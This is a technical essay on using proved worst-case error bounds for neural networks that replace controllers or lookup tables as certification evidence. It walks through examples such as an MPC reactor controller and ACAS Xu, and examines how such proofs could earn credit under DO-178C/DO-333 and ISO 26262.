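# Proved error bounds on neural networks as certification evidence for learned controllers

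## What is a worst-case error bound, and which learned controllers can have one?

A controller turns measurements into commands. For example, it may turn a temperature into a valve setting, or an altitude and a climb rate into a thrust. Engineers have long written controllers as formulas, lookup tables or optimisation routines. In some systems they now replace the original controller with a neural network, mostly because a small network needs far less computing time or memory than the controller it copies. A neural network is a function built from layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps. A training program sets the weights so that the outputs match a large collection of examples.

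The drawback is that a reviewer can read a formula line by line but learns very little from a few thousand fitted weights. Where a wrong command could injure someone, the developer needs some other way to show that the copy does the original's job. One candidate is a worst-case error bound, which is a number with a proof that the network's output never differs from the original's by more than that amount anywhere in a stated range of inputs.

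### A reactor controller and its copy

Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, built such a copy for a simulated chemical reactor. The reactor's state is the concentration of four chemicals, and every 30 seconds the controller sets the concentration of one of them in the feed to between 1.00 and 1.50 moles per litre. The original controller uses model predictive control (MPC), in which a solver searches for the ten commands that will steer the reactor best over the next five minutes while keeping every concentration within its limits. The controller applies only the first command, then searches again 30 seconds later. On a laptop, a search took 20.73 milliseconds on average and the network took 0.59, about 35 times faster. That speed might be useful on a drone with a cheap processor, though a reactor that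 gets a command only every 30 seconds hardly needs it.

Write f for the reference function (here the MPC law), N for the network, and X for the operating domain, the set of inputs under discussion. The approximation error at a single input x is f(x) − N(x). The claim that matters, in the form that Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues use in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025), is

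for all x in X, ‖f(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for the size of the difference, which is the absolute value when there is one output. When there are several, Mathiesen and colleagues take the largest difference in any one of them. The worst-case error bound is ε. For the reactor it is 0.05 moles per litre, a tenth of the range of the command.

Any number at least as large as the true maximum error is a valid ε, so a bound can be correct but useless. For the reactor, ε = 0.5 holds for every network whose output stays between 1.00 and 1.50, including one that ignores its inputs. The bound also applies only to inputs in X. Aviation uses a related but broader concept, the operational design domain. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines it as the operating conditions for which developers design a learned component, including the ranges and distribution of the operating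 parameters. X is only a set, so it doesn't specify which inputs are common.

The bound compares the network with f, which may itself be wrong. If a lookup table contains a mistake, a network that closely matches the table reproduces the mistake, and ε stays small.

### Why a small average error proves little

Suppose a table sets how far a cooling valve opens, from 0 to 100 per cent, according to a temperature between 0 and 100 °C. A network copies the table with an error of 0.1 percentage points almost everywhere, but in a strip 0.1 °C wide around 80 °C the error climbs to 40 points and falls back. The mean error over the whole range is only about 0.12 points, and a tester who tries 1,000 temperatures at random has a 37 per cent chance of missing the strip. If the strip is a hundred times narrower, the mean error falls to 0.10 points and the chance of missing the strip rises to 99 per cent,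 but the maximum error is still 40 points.

The problem with using a mean error gets worse once the controller is running, because the mean depends on how often each input occurs, and the controller influences that. If the valve is meant to hold a vessel at 80 °C, the vessel's temperature will be in or near the strip where the error is large for most of its working life.

Trained networks show milder versions of the same gap. Alsmeier and colleagues measured the error in 16,000 evaluations along 100 simulated runs of the reactor. The mean was 0.0000476 and the maximum was 0.000862, about 18 times larger. Their second example is a drone that moves only up and down, with a thrust command between −30 and 30 newtons. The network had an R² of 0.9999 on 10,000 validation points. R² measures fit, with 1 being perfect, and 0.9999 means that the typical error is about one per cent of the spread in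 the commands. Even on the training data, the error reached 1.92 newtons, about a fifth of the thrust the drone needs to hover.

In *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, Fabiani and Goulart (2021) were more exact because they computed the true maximum error instead of the largest error seen. They trained six networks on mean squared error to copy MPC laws for systems of masses joined by springs and dampers, with every command between −1 and 1. One network had a worst-case error of 0.283, or 14 per cent of the command range. Its average loss of control performance over 1,000 simulated starts was only about one part in 100,000, which gave no sign of an error that large. Another of the six, for a different arrangement of masses, lost roughly ten times as much performance on average but had a worst-case error of only 0.007. The plants differ, so the comparison is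 loose, but ranking these two networks by average loss would have favoured the one with the larger worst-case error.

### Existence, measurement and proof

Both papers justify using a neural network partly by the universal approximation theorem, which readers sometimes mistake for the guarantee they want. *Expressivity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) states the theorem in its usual form: for any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any ε greater than zero, there exists a neural network whose output stays within ε of the function everywhere on the set.

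A universal approximation theorem proves that there exists a network, possibly enormous, whose maximum error over all inputs is within a given bound. It doesn't provide a worst-case error bound for the particular network a developer has trained. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, accordingly treats approximation theory as an account of what networks can represent before anyone considers training. Theorems that also cover training are much weaker. *Approximation results for Gradient Descent trained Shallow Neural Networks in 1d* (2022) proves an error bound for weights that training can reach, but only for shallow networks with a single input, because so little theory exists for anything larger. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves that for a large family of classification problems, accurate and stable networks exist, but training with any fixed architecture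 gives networks that are either inaccurate or unstable.

A test-set error, by contrast, is measured on the developer's own network, but only at the tested inputs. A proved bound covers that network at every input in X. Mathiesen and colleagues frame the proof as a search for a counterexample, an x in X at which the error exceeds ε. If an exhaustive search finds none, the bound holds. They argue that simulation cannot replace this search because simulation is never exhaustive.

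The reactor paper separates these matters with unusual care. One lemma proves that a network can match a finite set of examples to any desired accuracy. The paper separately assumes that training will find such a network, and the team checked afterward that it had. The largest error over 6.4 million training points was 0.00138, against an allowance of 0.01. A theorem then extends the result to inputs between the training points, using limits on how steeply f and N can change. But Alsmeier and colleagues estimated the steepness of the MPC law at 10,000 points, and an estimate from samples can be too low. Their ε of 0.05 therefore depends on that estimate being high enough and on each state having a suitable training point nearby. If both conditions hold, the true maximum error is between 0.00138 and 0.05.

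### Components with a reference function, and components without

To prove an error bound ε, someone must be able to compute f(x), or at least upper and lower limits on it, for every x in X. Whether a learned component can have a proved bound depends more on this requirement than on the component's architecture.

Lookup tables, written algorithms and MPC laws meet this condition. The best-known table is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues turn advisories. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) explains that its tables take more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older avionics, and that 45 networks totalling about 3 megabytes approximate them. A table also needs an interpolation rule to define f between its grid points. A nonlinear MPC problem can have several solutions at one state, so Alsmeier and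 colleagues choose one consistent branch of solutions as f. The designer may instead reduce the inputs to a finite grid and require the network to agree with the reference at every point, which a program can check one entry at a time. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) addresses this problem.

Other networks model a physical system instead of copying a controller. EASA calls these surrogate models, and aircraft makers use them for flight dynamics and engine performance, among other things. Mathiesen and colleagues work with systems whose equations of motion are known, so f is given by those equations and a bound is possible. The bound does not cover how well the equations fit the actual aircraft, which only measurement can show. If the developer has only wind-tunnel or flight-test data, f is known only at the measured points, and any bound between them depends on an assumption about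 how smoothly the physics behaves.

Camera perception has no f, because nobody can write down the function that takes an image's pixel values to the correct answer to "is there a pedestrian?" Developers have only images that people have labelled, a kind of specification that Clavière and colleagues call pointwise and non-comprehensive. X is missing too, since nobody can define "all images a camera might record on a runway approach" in terms of pixels. A test set can give an error rate on labelled images, but there is no ε to prove, because f(x) is undefined for most x and so the error f(x) − N(x) is too.

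A policy trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, also lacks a reference. The training program adjusts the policy using rewards that the designer can compute, but these score the effects of actions and do not identify the correct command in each state. For a small enough problem, the designer could compute the best command in every state and use the resulting table as a reference. However, designers mostly use reinforcement learning when that computation is infeasible. This category matters more now that EASA (2026) has released for consultation a third issue of its guidance, which extends to reinforcement learning.

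An existing network can always serve as the reference function f. Mathiesen and colleagues, for example, apply their method to network compression, where a small network replaces a large one. The resulting ε bounds how much compression changed the output, but it is not evidence that the large network was right.

### What can be proved without a reference

Output limits are the easiest property to guarantee. A line of code after the network clips any command outside the permitted range, so the limits hold for every input, although a command within them can still be wrong. Fabiani and Goulart add that, for networks that have a reference, clipping preserves an error bound ε proved beforehand. The reference, an MPC law, already respects the limits, so clipping cannot move the network's output further from it.

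Local robustness means that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output, or leave a classification unchanged. EASA's definition of model stability has this form, requiring that outputs differ by less than ε when inputs differ by less than δ. Here ε limits the difference between the model's own outputs at two nearby inputs, whereas in an error bound it limits the difference between the model's output and a reference. A network that gives the same output for every input is therefore perfectly stable, even where that output is wrong. Proofs of local robustness also usually cover only the neighbourhood of a given input, so proving it at many inputs still leaves out the space between those neighbourhoods.

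A proof that the system stays inside a safe envelope is the most valuable substitute and the hardest to get. Clavière and colleagues model the aircraft and the controller together and compute a set that is certain to contain every state the two can reach. If no state in that set is a collision, which they define as another aircraft within 500 feet, the system is safe in the model. The proof doesn't use the tables, so the method would work equally well for a policy that never had any. It does need equations for everything outside the network. Here, the model assumes that both aircraft fly at the same altitude and at constant speed, and that the intruder flies straight. For a network that reads camera images, the equations would have to include the camera and the scene it views.

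### "Certified" and "certification"

In the titles of research papers, "certified" means mathematically proved, usually by a stated method, and doesn't imply a regulator's involvement. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) is about networks whose robustness a fast interval calculation can confirm. It shows why the method matters with two networks that compute exactly the same function but arrange their weights differently. A quick proof technique can succeed on one and fail on the other.

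Certification is an authority's approval of a product. To get it, a developer seeks certification credit, which is the authority's acceptance that a piece of evidence satisfies a stated objective. Authorities approve much software on the basis of reviews and tests, without any mathematical proof, and a proof does not oblige them to approve anything. Even EASA's guidance on machine learning includes a disclaimer that it is no "warranty of fitness to obtain a final EASA approval".

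The main standard for aviation software is DO-178C, published in Europe as ED-12C. It prescribes activities that developers carry out to show that software meets its requirements. The amount of evidence needed depends on the design assurance level (DAL), which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Level A is linked to a target for the aircraft's systems, which Clavière and colleagues give as a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour.

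ISO 26262 is the international standard for hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, according to how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could still control it. D is the strictest level, unlike in aviation, where the strictest is DAL A.

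Both standards predate the wide use of learned components. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) traces the poor fit of DO-178 to a shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development. Clavière and colleagues point out that developers of neural networks usually have no complete specification, and that where they have one, training does not guarantee that the network meets it. The first problem largely disappears for a network that copies a table or an MPC law, because the reference function defines the correct output at every input. A proved ε addresses the second, but it shows only that the network matches its specification to within ε, so somebody has to write a requirement that permits the difference.

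## Could a proved error bound earn credit under DO-178C?

Under DO-178C, a requirement that a network differ from its reference by at most ε would sit near the top of a long chain of documents. A proof of that bound can earn credit only for the objectives it addresses. Rapita Systems, which makes software-testing tools, counts 71 objectives in the standard, 43 of them about verification. Fewer apply at lower design assurance levels.

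### How DO-178C builds confidence

Software developers receive system requirements, including safety requirements, from the engineers who design the aircraft's systems. Brown, Delseny and colleagues describe the next steps in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*. Developers first write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. They use these to write low-level requirements and a software architecture, detailed enough to code from. Programmers then write the source code, and a compiler turns it into executable object code, the binary file that runs on the aircraft.

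After each step, somebody checks the result against what went into it. They review or analyze documents and source code, and they test executable code with tests derived from the requirements, using both normal and abnormal inputs. Developers also keep trace links, so a reviewer can go from any requirement to the code that implements it, and from any line of code to the requirement that justifies it.

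Further objectives concern the testing itself. Reviewers confirm that every requirement has tests, and a tool measures structural coverage by recording which parts of the code those tests ran. If no test reached some code, then a test or a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose in normal operation. The coverage criteria are stricter at higher DALs.

DAL D requires no structural coverage. For a line of code that sounds a warning if the airspeed is low and the flaps are up, DAL C requires statement coverage, so one test that sounds the warning is enough. DAL B adds decision coverage, so testers also need a case in which the warning stays silent. DAL A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes three tests: low airspeed with flaps up, low airspeed with flaps down, and high airspeed with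 flaps up. At DAL A, developers must also verify any compiler-added code that they can't trace to the source code, as Rapita Systems' *Verifying additional code for DO-178C* explains.

None of this establishes that the requirements are safe. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (Joyce, 2011) notes that DO-178B, the previous edition, is not a safety standard, because the safety requirements come from outside it. DO-178B does have a good record on whether software implements its requirements correctly. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports no fatalities since 1992 from software that wrongly implemented its requirements. However, projects could spend up to seven times more on verification than on other development activities.

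### Where a network breaks the scheme

Training sets all of a network's weights together, so nobody can say which requirement any given weight implements. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) concludes that developers cannot meet the traceability objectives for a trained model.

A neural network meets structural coverage too easily. The code that runs it is mostly a few loops that multiply, add and apply a simple nonlinear step, so nearly every input executes the same statements. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which one randomly picked input executed 100 per cent of the code. The weights determine the network's behaviour, but a coverage tool does not examine them.

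A lookup table has this problem too. A few tests can cover the interpolation code completely and still miss a wrong entry. But unlike a network's weight, each table entry has a meaning of its own, such as the angle to use at a given speed and altitude, so a reviewer can compare it with the data it came from.

DO-178C treats tables as parameter data items, meaning data that changes a program's behaviour without changing its code. Dmitriev and colleagues considered classifying a network's weights this way. The developer would then have to verify all of the program's behaviour that results from the weights, which Dmitriev and colleagues judged impossible for large networks. That judgement looks too pessimistic for a small network with a reference function, because a worst-case error bound constrains the output at every input in X, which is close to what the rule requires.

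One approach treats the trained network as a set of low-level requirements, with training finished before software development begins. This follows an example in DO-331, the supplement on model-based development, where engineers draw a control law as a diagram and programmers or tools turn the diagram into code. A network suits this arrangement because it already specifies the exact arithmetic steps. However, DO-178C requires somebody to verify that low-level requirements are accurate, consistent and traceable, and people cannot do that by reading weights.

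### What DO-333 allows

DO-178B mentioned formal methods, meaning mathematical proof about software, only as a possible alternative to the usual checks. According to Joyce, applicants had to persuade the certification authority by themselves, and Airbus did so for the A380 with some difficulty. DO-178C came out in late 2011 with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333.

DO-333 defines a formal method as a formal model combined with a formal analysis, and it recognises theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation as kinds of analysis. Theorem proving builds a logical argument, and model checking explores every behaviour of a model. Abstract interpretation computes with ranges or other sets guaranteed to contain every value the program could produce. Bound propagation is abstract interpretation applied to a neural network. It passes input ranges through the network layer by layer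 to get ranges guaranteed to contain the outputs.

Developers who want credit must meet three conditions, which Brown and colleagues set out while they were helping to draft the supplement:

- The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning. A trained network passes easily, since it is a formula.
- The method must be sound, so that it never declares a false property true. AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards* quotes the published supplement to the same effect: an unsound analysis doesn't count as formal.
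- The developer must state and justify every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can deliver.

The last two conditions would exclude some bounds that research papers call certified. For example, the reactor controller's ε of 0.05 rests on a sampled estimate of how steep the MPC law is, so the method could certify a false bound. To use DO-333, the team would have to prove a limit on the steepness or derive ε another way.

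A formal model must also be a conservative representation, which means that anything true of the model is true of the real thing. Joyce gives the example of a power switch with three inputs. If an engineer simplifies the model by leaving one out, an analysis may prove that the power stays off until a certain signal arrives, when in fact the omitted input can also turn it on. Rounding creates the same risk for networks. A proof in exact arithmetic doesn't automatically cover a processor that rounds every intermediate result, so the analysis has to allow for the rounding.

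When these conditions hold, a proof can replace some tests as well as reviews of requirements and source code. A group at Airbus has done this on parts of the A400M, A380 and A350 software, in a process that Moy and Ledinot call unit proof. An engineer writes the low-level requirement for each function as a contract, with a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. Once the function is written in C, a proof tool tries to show that the code fulfils the contract for every permitted input. Airbus found this less work overall than unit testing, mainly because engineers can rerun the proofs when the software changes.

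An error bound has the same form as one of these contracts. The precondition is that the input lies in X, and the postcondition is that the output lies within ε of the reference. The bound is harder to prove because the proof tool must also represent the reference, which is a whole table or optimisation routine.

Dassault-Aviation's experiments on flight control software for its Falcon jets are mathematically closer to network verification. Its engineers wanted to prove that a few hundred assertions, mostly limits on the range of a variable, hold even when inputs are abnormal. They proved about 85 per cent of them with a tool that passes intervals through the code and accounts for floating-point arithmetic, and used theorem provers for the rest. Interval methods have therefore already been applied to avionics software, in units averaging about 50,000 lines, although engineers had designed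 that code.

Some testing always remains. Brown and colleagues expected tests to stay the primary means of verifying executable code, since a proof about source code applies to the binary only if the developer shows that compilation preserved the proved property. Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) confirms that the objectives for executable code don't change when a developer uses proofs instead of tests. The difference comes in the objectives that check the verification itself. There, DO-333 replaces structural coverage with four activities:

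1. Show that the proof covers each requirement completely, and verify every assumption behind it.
2. Show that the set of requirements is complete, so that every input condition has a specified output.
3. Show that no output depends on an input that it should not depend on.
4. Find code that serves no requirement, by review or by an analysis that is not formal.

When the supplement appeared, its drafters thought it practical to establish coverage of a component by proof or by testing, but not by a combination. Joyce explains that if developers use any testing to show that the executable code complies, the conventional structural coverage requirements apply again. That could mean almost as much testing for ordinary software as without proofs. A single test may achieve structural coverage of a network, but that coverage is meaningless, and an authority that knows this has good reason to ask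 for other evidence.

### One requirement, objective by objective

Suppose a flight computer looks up an aircraft's tailplane angle in a table indexed by airspeed, altitude and weight, and the developer replaces the table with a small neural network. The high-level requirement is "For every airspeed, altitude and weight in X, the commanded angle shall be within 0.1 degrees of the value interpolated from the reference table." The trained network serves as the low-level requirements, and the developer has a sound proof that its error is at most 0.1 degrees everywhere in X.

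| DO-178C objective | Levels | What the proof could do | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements comply with system requirements | A–D | Cannot touch | Showing that an error of 0.1 degrees is acceptable |
| High-level requirements are accurate and consistent | A–D | Could help, because the requirement has an exact mathematical form | Reviewing the table, the interpolation rule and the limits of X |
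| Low-level requirements comply with high-level requirements | A–C | Could satisfy for this requirement | Any other requirement on the output, such as smoothness |
| Algorithms are accurate | A–C | Could satisfy for approximation error | Rounding, if the proof used exact arithmetic |
| Low-level requirements are traceable to high-level requirements | A–C | Could help, by tying the whole network to the requirement | A reason for each weight |
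| Executable code complies with high-level requirements | A–D | Could help, by replacing some tests | Evidence that the binary preserves the bound, and integration tests |
| Executable code is robust | A–D | Could help with unusual values inside X | Inputs outside X, and missing or invalid inputs |
| Tests cover the code structure | A–C, stricter at B and A | Could help, through DO-333's four replacement activities | Reviews of completeness, data flow and unused code |
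| Executable code is compatible with the target computer | A–D | Cannot touch | Tests of timing, memory and interfaces on the real hardware |

The proof is strongest as evidence of accuracy. Whether the network meets the requirement is a mathematical question, and a sound proof settles it for every input in X, which no finite set of tests could do.

If the system requirement is only to "use the table", the 0.1-degree tolerance is something the software team added. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement, and the team must pass it to the people who assess system safety. Brown and colleagues state that formal methods cannot show that a derived requirement is correct or justified, so people have to review it. For instance, the safety team might know that the aircraft tolerates an angle error of 0.3 degrees and that the actuator accounts for 0.2 of that. A network error of 0.1 degrees would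 then use up the rest, leaving no margin for sensor error.

Robustness depends on what happens at the edge of X. Dassault's engineers dealt with abnormal inputs by widening the intervals in their proofs. The tailplane team could also prove the bound over a larger X than the aircraft should need, provided that the table gives sensible values there. For inputs outside that larger X, a few lines of ordinary code, which programmers can trace and test in the usual way, can limit each input to X or reject it before the network runs. The network then receives only inputs that the proof covers, but somebody still has to decide what the tailplane should do when the airspeed sensor fails.

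A proved error bound can support only one of the two directions of traceability. According to Brown and colleagues, a developer can demonstrate the link from requirement to design by proving that the design fully satisfies the requirement, and a proof of ε does that for the network as a whole. To demonstrate the link from design back to requirement, the developer must show that each part of the design is necessary for some requirement. Trained networks would usually fail this test if an authority applied it to individual weights, because developers can often delete many weights with little effect on the output. An authority might accept the network as one indivisible item, much as it might accept a polynomial without a separate reason for each coefficient, but DO-333 doesn't guarantee this.

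The proof is stronger evidence against unintended behaviour than its place in the table suggests. Structural coverage finds code that no test ran, which is only an indirect sign of possible unintended behaviour. A proved bound rules out any error larger than 0.1 degrees inside X, whatever the cause. The error could still swing from +0.1 to −0.1 degrees between two neighbouring airspeeds, so the tailplane might move suddenly by 0.2 degrees where the lookup table is flat. If that matters, the team needs another requirement that limits how fast the output may change, and a separate proof that the network meets it.

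A network with several outputs could also violate DO-333's rule on data flow. In a typical network every output depends on every input, even where the reference has no such dependency. If one network set both the tailplane angle and a fuel valve, the valve might respond very slightly to a quantity that should not affect it. The bound would limit the size of that response but would not remove the dependency. Using a separate network for each output would avoid the problem.

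A proved error bound can't show that the software is compatible with the target computer, because it doesn't cover running time or memory use. Testers must run the binary on the real hardware with its real interfaces. A network makes part of this work easier because it performs nearly the same operations for every input, so its running time varies little, whereas an optimisation routine may need many more steps for some inputs than for others. The developer must also assess the proof tool under the rules for tool qualification, because a faulty tool could report a bound that doesn't hold.

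### Can the standard apply to networks at all?

Clavière and colleagues think a proved error bound could not earn credit under DO-178C. They doubt that anyone can show a network to be exactly right, because training leaves errors in it, and they would replace item-level verification with a safety proof for the whole system. Their objection is decisive against a requirement to reproduce the table exactly, but much weaker against one that permits an error of ε. Someone would still have to justify the choice of ε, and for a safety-critical function that may take a whole-system analysis much like the one Clavière and colleagues recommend.

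The standards bodies took a similar view of networks in general. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988, 2021), also published by its European partner EUROCAE as ER-022, is a statement of concerns that compares existing aerospace standards with the way developers build machine-learning systems. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, reports the SAE document's conclusion that traditional development assurance is not enough on its own, and lists its main concerns: requirements that exist only as data, gaps in training sets, unintended behaviour, models that people cannot interpret, and probabilistic components that must work alongside deterministic ones.

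Most of these concerns apply less to a network that copies a table. The table is an explicit requirement, and the developer can generate as many correct training examples from it as they want. Even if the training set had a gap, a proof over X would expose any error there larger than ε. The bound is a fixed limit rather than a probability, so engineers can add it to other tolerances as usual. The weights are still hard to interpret, but this matters less when a proof already limits the network's error.

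Dmitriev and colleagues argue that developers can use DO-178C unchanged for DAL D systems. In a follow-up, *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel tried this on a hypothetical product, a network that finds airport signs in camera images during taxiing. The product would be DAL D if it were only a convenience for the pilot, DAL C if it could brake the aircraft, and DAL B or A if it steered a pilotless aircraft.

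At DAL D they list eleven development and verification objectives, none of which concerns low-level requirements, source code or structural coverage. The developer writes ordinary requirements and tests the network against them as a black box. They required 95 per cent precision and measured over 99 per cent on roughly 150 images from a flight simulator and 50 frames from YouTube videos. They conclude that a developer can meet every DAL D objective, although they ran the tests on a PC and left the work on target hardware to conventional methods.

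Passing at DAL D is a modest result because the standard sets no requirements for the network's internals at that level, so the hard objectives don't apply. The 99 per cent figure is also weak evidence of how the network would perform on new images. When the network did badly on the test images, the team studied the failures, corrected the data and retrained it until it passed, so those images were no longer an independent check.

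For DAL C, *Runway Sign Classifier*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, adds a second network with a different design, built by different people in a different programming language and trained on images from another simulator. A monitor compares the two networks and blocks the output if they disagree about the type of sign or if their boxes around it overlap too little. The paper argues that each network then needs to meet only DAL D for the system to meet DAL C.

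They analysed 23 further objectives that apply at DAL C. They report meeting 14 directly, covering 4 by testing the model instead of the executable code, and justifying 5 by the two-network architecture. However, their table credits the architecture with only four: identifying derived low-level requirements, tracing low-level requirements, covering them with tests, and statement coverage. A neural network cannot meet these four in the usual way. The fifth, an analysis of how parts of the code affect each other, was left to conventional methods, and they did not carry it out.

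For those four objectives, the argument is that the monitor will catch errors, and the networks themselves still lack the evidence. That works only if the two networks rarely make the same mistake. Nobody has proved this, and both networks learned from simulated scenery. The monitor is also lenient, accepting two boxes whose shared area is as little as 32 per cent of the area they cover together. The team chose that threshold to keep the system available more than 95 per cent of the time. A regulator may also reject the approach, since Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA allows no reduction in level merely because a learned component is part of a larger system.

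A proved error bound could not have helped here, because a camera network has no reference function. For a network that copies a table, such a bound could supply some of the evidence that Dmitriev and colleagues had to replace with a second network. It would at least partly meet the requirement to trace the design, and DO-333 offers a way to replace statement coverage. At DAL D the bound would earn little formal credit, since black-box tests already satisfy the objectives. Its value under DO-178C therefore starts at DAL C and increases towards DAL A, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept no machine learning at DAL A or B.

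## Could it earn credit under ISO 26262 and the newer road-vehicle standards?

Suppose a carmaker wants to replace a braking controller, which uses an optimisation routine to choose how hard to brake, with a small neural network that copies it. The car drives itself on motorways, so no driver is ready to brake. ISO 26262 covers the whole path from the hazard to the software, whereas under DO-178C the software team would receive its safety requirements from elsewhere.

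### From a hazard to a software requirement

The process begins with the concept phase. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) sets out three activities for this phase. Engineers first define the item, which is the function and everything it connects to. They then carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment, listing how the function could misbehave and the situations in which that would hurt someone. For example, the braking controller might brake too weakly behind a stationary queue, or brake hard for no reason with a lorry close behind.

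The engineers score each hazardous situation for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3). The highest score on all three gives ASIL D, and each step down on any scale lowers the ASIL by one level. If an attentive driver could usually brake in time, controllability would fall from C3 to C2 and the ASIL from D to C. Below ASIL A, ordinary quality management is enough. LDRA's *ISO 26262* gives automatic braking as an example of an ASIL D system and in-car entertainment as an example of ASIL A.

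For each hazard with an ASIL, the engineers write a safety goal for the whole vehicle, such as "The car shall not hit a stationary vehicle because it braked too weakly." The third activity, the functional safety concept, divides the goal into requirements for the sensors, the controller and the brakes. System engineers then refine these requirements, and Part 6 of the standard applies from the software safety requirements onward. A requirement inherits the ASIL of its goal unless engineers split the goal between independent elements. The network might end up with the ASIL D requirement "For every input in X, the commanded deceleration shall be within 0.2 m/s² of the reference controller's command."

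### Where a proof stands in Part 6

Part 6 lists methods in tables and grades each one by ASIL. Two plus signs mean "highly recommended", one means "recommended", and a circle means no recommendation for or against. The developer chooses a suitable combination and gives a rationale for it, so even a highly recommended method is not strictly compulsory. The testing grades below come from Rapita Systems, and the last two rows give the 2018 edition's grades for mathematical methods.

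| Method | A | B | C | D | Use for a network that copies a controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements-based test | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ | Checks the 0.2 m/s² limit at chosen inputs |
| Interface test | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ | Checks units, ranges and signal order |
| Back-to-back test | + | + | ++ | ++ | Compares two versions on the same inputs |
| Fault injection test | + | + | + | ++ | Shows what happens when, say, a weight changes in memory |
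| Resource usage test | + | + | + | ++ | Measures running time and memory |
| Formal verification | o | o | + | + | Proves the limit for every input in X |
| Abstract interpretation | + | + | + | + | Could include bound propagation |

A proof therefore never gets the top grade, which tests against the requirements always get. The table lists abstract interpretation for every ASIL, but the term there refers to analysing program code, usually to rule out errors such as overflow. An assessor would have to agree that passing ranges through a trained network is the same kind of analysis.

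Whether a proof may replace tests depends on the rationale, and NVIDIA has published one in *Traceability to ISO 26262*. It describes a process for software in SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language in which requirements can be written as contracts. The GNATprove tool then tries to prove that the code fulfils them, much as in Airbus's unit proof. NVIDIA's engineers do not test requirements that the tool has proved, on the grounds that "formal proofs provide enough confidence". A fully proved unit needs no interface tests either.

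The process also accepts gaps in structural coverage if the code that tests missed belongs to a fully proved subprogram. At ASIL D, a proof is the only explanation NVIDIA allows for a coverage gap. Engineers do not have to trace proved requirements to individual parts of the design, because there is little risk left that the design fails to meet them. If the same argument were applied to a network, they would not have to find a reason for each weight.

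This is NVIDIA's own case for compliance, and an assessor could reject it. According to Just Auto's *Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL)*, Zenseact, which develops driver-assistance software, also chose SPARK to satisfy the recommendations for ASIL C and D, after comparing several formal methods in 2018.

Neither precedent extends easily to trained weights. NVIDIA's process excludes configuration and calibration data, the numbers engineers load alongside the code to adapt it to a particular car. Network weights look much more like calibration data than code. Even if GNATprove showed that the loop multiplying the weights never overflows, the network could still command braking at half the right rate. A worst-case error bound would supply the missing evidence, but the developer would have to write a new rationale for it.

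The back-to-back test is a helpful starting point for that rationale. It normally compares a design model with the code made from it, and a developer can compare the reference controller with the network in the same way. The proof extends the comparison to every input in X. It would still make sense to run some of the tests, because they take little effort and could reveal that the bound was proved for an older version of the weights.

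DO-178C gives a developer a clearer target than ISO 26262 because its supplement DO-333 lists what must replace structural coverage, whereas under ISO 26262 the developer must argue that the chosen methods are enough. A proof is therefore easier to propose under ISO 26262, but it is harder to predict whether it will be accepted. "Credit" also has a looser meaning under ISO 26262, since a functional safety assessor decides whether to accept the evidence, and the assessor may work for the carmaker if sufficiently independent of the project. Under either standard, the developer must also justify confidence in the proof tool.

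### Is the remaining error a fault?

A network that meets its 0.2 m/s² requirement still differs from the reference almost everywhere. ISO 26262 has two categories of fault that might describe this difference. According to OneSpin, systematic faults enter during development, through human error or a faulty tool or method, and random faults arise during operation from external effects. Approximation error comes from training and is the same each time the same input occurs, so it cannot be a random fault, and a failure rate per hour would be meaningless.

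Whether the network's error is a systematic fault depends on the requirement. If the network must reproduce the reference exactly, it has a systematic fault at nearly every input, and retraining will only change the size and location of the errors. If the requirement allows a difference of up to 0.2 m/s², only larger errors are faults, and the proof shows that there are none in X.

However, the car could meet that requirement and still hit the queue. ISO 26262 would offer little help, because it covers only malfunctions. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2011), the previous edition, explicitly excludes nominal performance, including that of brake systems and adaptive cruise control. The third edition seems likely to keep this limit, since the working draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* again covers only malfunctioning behaviour.

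ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its specification or performance is not good enough. It also covers foreseeable misuse. Unlike ISO 26262, it does not use ASILs. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun that blinds a camera. They test known hazardous scenarios and search for others until they can argue that the remaining risk meets a criterion they set beforehand.

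The classification therefore changes what the developer has to do. A systematic fault in an ASIL D function calls for correction, and the ASIL determines how rigorous the verification must be. A performance limitation, however, may stay in the product if the developer shows that the resulting risk is acceptable across realistic driving.

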